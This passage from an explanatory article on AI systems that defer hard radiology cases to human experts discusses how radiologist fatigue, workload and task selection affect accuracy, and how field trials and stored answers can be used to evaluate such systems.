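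Radiologists might react in the opposite way. Pesenti and colleagues also discuss research on baggage screening and mammography, where trained staff missed more targets when targets were rare. If radiologists did the same here, a queue with more collapsed lungs would help them notice the condition, and answers from ordinary reading lists would understate E. All three experiments relied mainly on members of the public, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much its radiologists' accuracy would change.

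### Workload and the time of day

A radiologist's accuracy may also fall as the number of deferred films grows. Suppose our radiologist reads 19 of the first 20 deferred films correctly and 17 of the next 20, an average of 90%. Because of that average, the hospital sends 20 more hard films in the same session, expecting 18 correct readings. The radiologist is now tired and reads only 15 correctly. Model A would have read 16 correctly, so the hospital loses one correct diagnosis instead of gaining two.

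*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* simulates experts whose accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. One simulated expert starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Only deferred cases tire the expert, who doesn't recover until the next session. Once the warm-up is over, each deferral therefore makes the expert's later answers in that session slightly less reliable. The usual case-by-case rule ignores this effect, but the best decision on one case depends on how many difficult cases are still to come.

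Mou and colleagues instead assume in their simulations that an expert's accuracy depends on the time, or on how far the session has progressed, whether or not the system defers. If they are right, a hospital can adjust stored answers for the time of day when deferred films arrive, provided the file records when experts gave those answers. If fatigue depends on the number of deferred films, the hospital needs readings from sessions with different workloads. Workload can also delay answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models this delay but assumes that experts are always right, so it can't show whether a long queue makes them less accurate.

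There is some evidence that experts' accuracy drifts over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The share of cancer-free mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found that only nine of the more than 2,500 people who labelled CIFAR-10H lost more than ten points of accuracy between the two halves of their session, though that task was short and easy.

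Most of the evidence that tracking drift helps comes from simulated experts. For the chest X-ray test, Mou and colleagues took a weekly pattern from a study of trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make differences between methods easier to see. The improvement in that test is therefore not an estimate of what a hospital would gain. Their replay of real answers is more realistic, but it can't show how people respond to deferral, because the annotators labelled every picture they received.

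### Noticing when an expert recovers

A system that learns from its own log has data on the radiologist's accuracy only for the films it deferred. If the radiologist makes several mistakes in the morning, the system may start giving the hard films to the model. The radiologist may be back at 90% accuracy by the afternoon, but the log contains no new readings, so the system could keep using a model that is right on 80% of those films. Mou and colleagues point out this problem and suggest occasionally deferring a case just to gather feedback.

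A system that defers only occasionally is slow to detect an expert's recovery. If it sent the radiologist one hard film in ten, it would need 200 hard films to collect 20 readings, which is barely enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 70%, and the lunch break would be over long before then. A known daily pattern is more useful for such short changes. When the simulated annotators followed the same pattern in training and testing, withholding all feedback lowered the accuracy of Mou and colleagues' system by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an annotator's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, raising the system's accuracy by up to 0.58 points.

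### What a field trial can measure

The most direct way to include all these changes is to test the system with working radiologists, which could be done in breast screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, describes designs in which software clears the lowest-risk examinations without a human reading and leaves the rest to one or two radiologists. In studies of these designs, the software cleared 20% to 70% of examinations. In another design, the software also recalls the highest-risk women by itself.

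*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on GEMINI, a field study in which two people read every mammogram and a third decided if they disagreed. None of them could see the software's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software recommended recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed her mammogram again with suspicious regions marked.

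GEMINI therefore recorded both a human and a software opinion on the same mammograms. An evaluator who also knows which women had cancer could use these to calculate E − S for any deferral rule. But the first readers saw every mammogram, so their answers don't show how they would answer if the software had removed the easy ones. The panel's answers don't show this either, because its members knew that the software had disagreed and had instructions to recall women with even subtle signs of cancer.

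A randomised trial could compare a deferring system with ordinary practice. Suppose radiologists read all the films in one arm, while in the other Model A reads the films it accepts and defers the rest to radiologists. Model A also runs in the ordinary arm, without showing radiologists its output, to identify the films it would have deferred. The table gives possible results per hundred films.

| | Radiologist reads everything | Deferral with Model A |
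|---|---|---|
| 60 films the model accepts | 59 right | 58 right |
| 40 films the model rejects | 36 right | 34 right |
| All 100 films | 95 right | 92 right |

The trial estimates that deferral produces three fewer correct diagnoses per hundred films than having radiologists read every film. One is lost because the model replaces the radiologist on 60 films, and two are lost because radiologists do worse on the rejected films when they receive only those. An evaluation based on the ordinary readings would have missed the loss of two and predicted a team score of 0.94.

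The trial still doesn't measure E − S on the deferred films, because the model's answers on those films affect neither arm's result. If the vendor logged those answers and 32 were right, τ_ATD is (34 − 32) / 40 = 0.05. If 38 were right, it is (34 − 38) / 40 = −0.10. The trial would show a loss of three in both cases, so the hospital needs the logged answers to tell whether it should stop deferring those films.

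The trial should randomise radiologists or whole sessions instead of single films. A radiologist who switched between workflows from one film to the next would carry fatigue and expectations from one workflow into the other. The trial also needs to be fairly large. Even if we ignore differences between radiologists, detecting a drop from 90% to 85% on rejected films with 80% power takes about 700 rejected films per arm, or 1,750 films per arm in total.

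### Applying an old trial to a new model

By the time a trial ends, the vendor may have replaced the model. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) note that repeating a trial for every update is usually infeasible. They show how to calculate a range for the new model's effect from the old trial. This requires the correct diagnosis for each patient and the new model's predictions for the same patients. They also assume that:

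- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than a wrong one would.
- People trust a model more if it does better on similar patients. More trust can't make outcomes worse when the prediction is right, or better when it is wrong.
- After a neutral prediction, such as a deferral, the outcome doesn't depend on how good the model is.
- Outcomes lie between known limits, such as 0 and 1.

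Suppose the old and new models defer the same 40 of 100 patients, and radiologists diagnosed 36 of them correctly in the trial. Under the neutral-prediction assumption, radiologists would also diagnose 36 correctly with the new model. Both models are right on another 50 patients, of whom 49 received a correct final diagnosis in the trial. If the new model is at least as good as the old one on similar patients, 49 or 50 would receive a correct diagnosis with the new model. The new model corrects the old one's predictions for the last ten patients. Four of them received a correct final diagnosis in the trial, so between four and ten would with the new model. In total, the new model would lead to between 89 and 96 correct diagnoses.

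The assumption about neutral predictions conflicts most with the experiments on deferral. Zhang and colleagues explain it as meaning that after a deferral, the physician behaves as if there were no model. But a better model may defer fewer films or a different mix of films, which could affect how the radiologist reads the 40 films that both models defer. The method works without this assumption, though the range may be wider.

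A trial can help check the assumption. Zhang and colleagues treat an arm without a model as one that defers every case, so outcomes on the films the model defers should be the same in both arms. In the table above, the radiologists got 36 right in one arm and 34 in the other. If a larger trial confirmed that difference, it would contradict the assumption. Finding no difference wouldn't prove the assumption, since a future model could change how radiologists work.

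### Why developers still use stored answers

Most researchers can't replace stored answers with human experiments. Palomba and colleagues' experiments alone covered 350 combinations of system, data set and coverage. Testing each combination with about 200 participants, as in the three experiments above, would have taken about 70,000 people. Stored answers cost almost nothing to reuse, and other researchers can repeat the comparison exactly. Stored answers are often the only human data available before a hospital installs a system.

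Estimates based on the answers of people who don't know about the delegation can also be accurate. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, these people were 23.7 points more accurate than the model on delegated pictures, and people who knew about the delegation were 24.5 points more accurate.

Experts' stored test-set answers are most reliable for comparing systems that would defer similar cases in similar numbers, because any change in the experts' behaviour should then affect the systems about equally. They are less reliable for choosing a deferral threshold, because the threshold determines both how many cases experts receive and which kinds.

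A hospital can also work out how much radiologists' behaviour would have to change to overturn its conclusion. Model A's gain disappears if the radiologist's accuracy on the rejected films drops by ten points, which is about how much accuracy fell in the lopsided galaxy groups. The same drop would not eliminate Model B's gain of 30 points. Before relying on the stored figure for Model A, the hospital could ask radiologists to read some batches containing only rejected films, with the message they would see in use. Two hundred readings would measure one radiologist's accuracy to within about four points.
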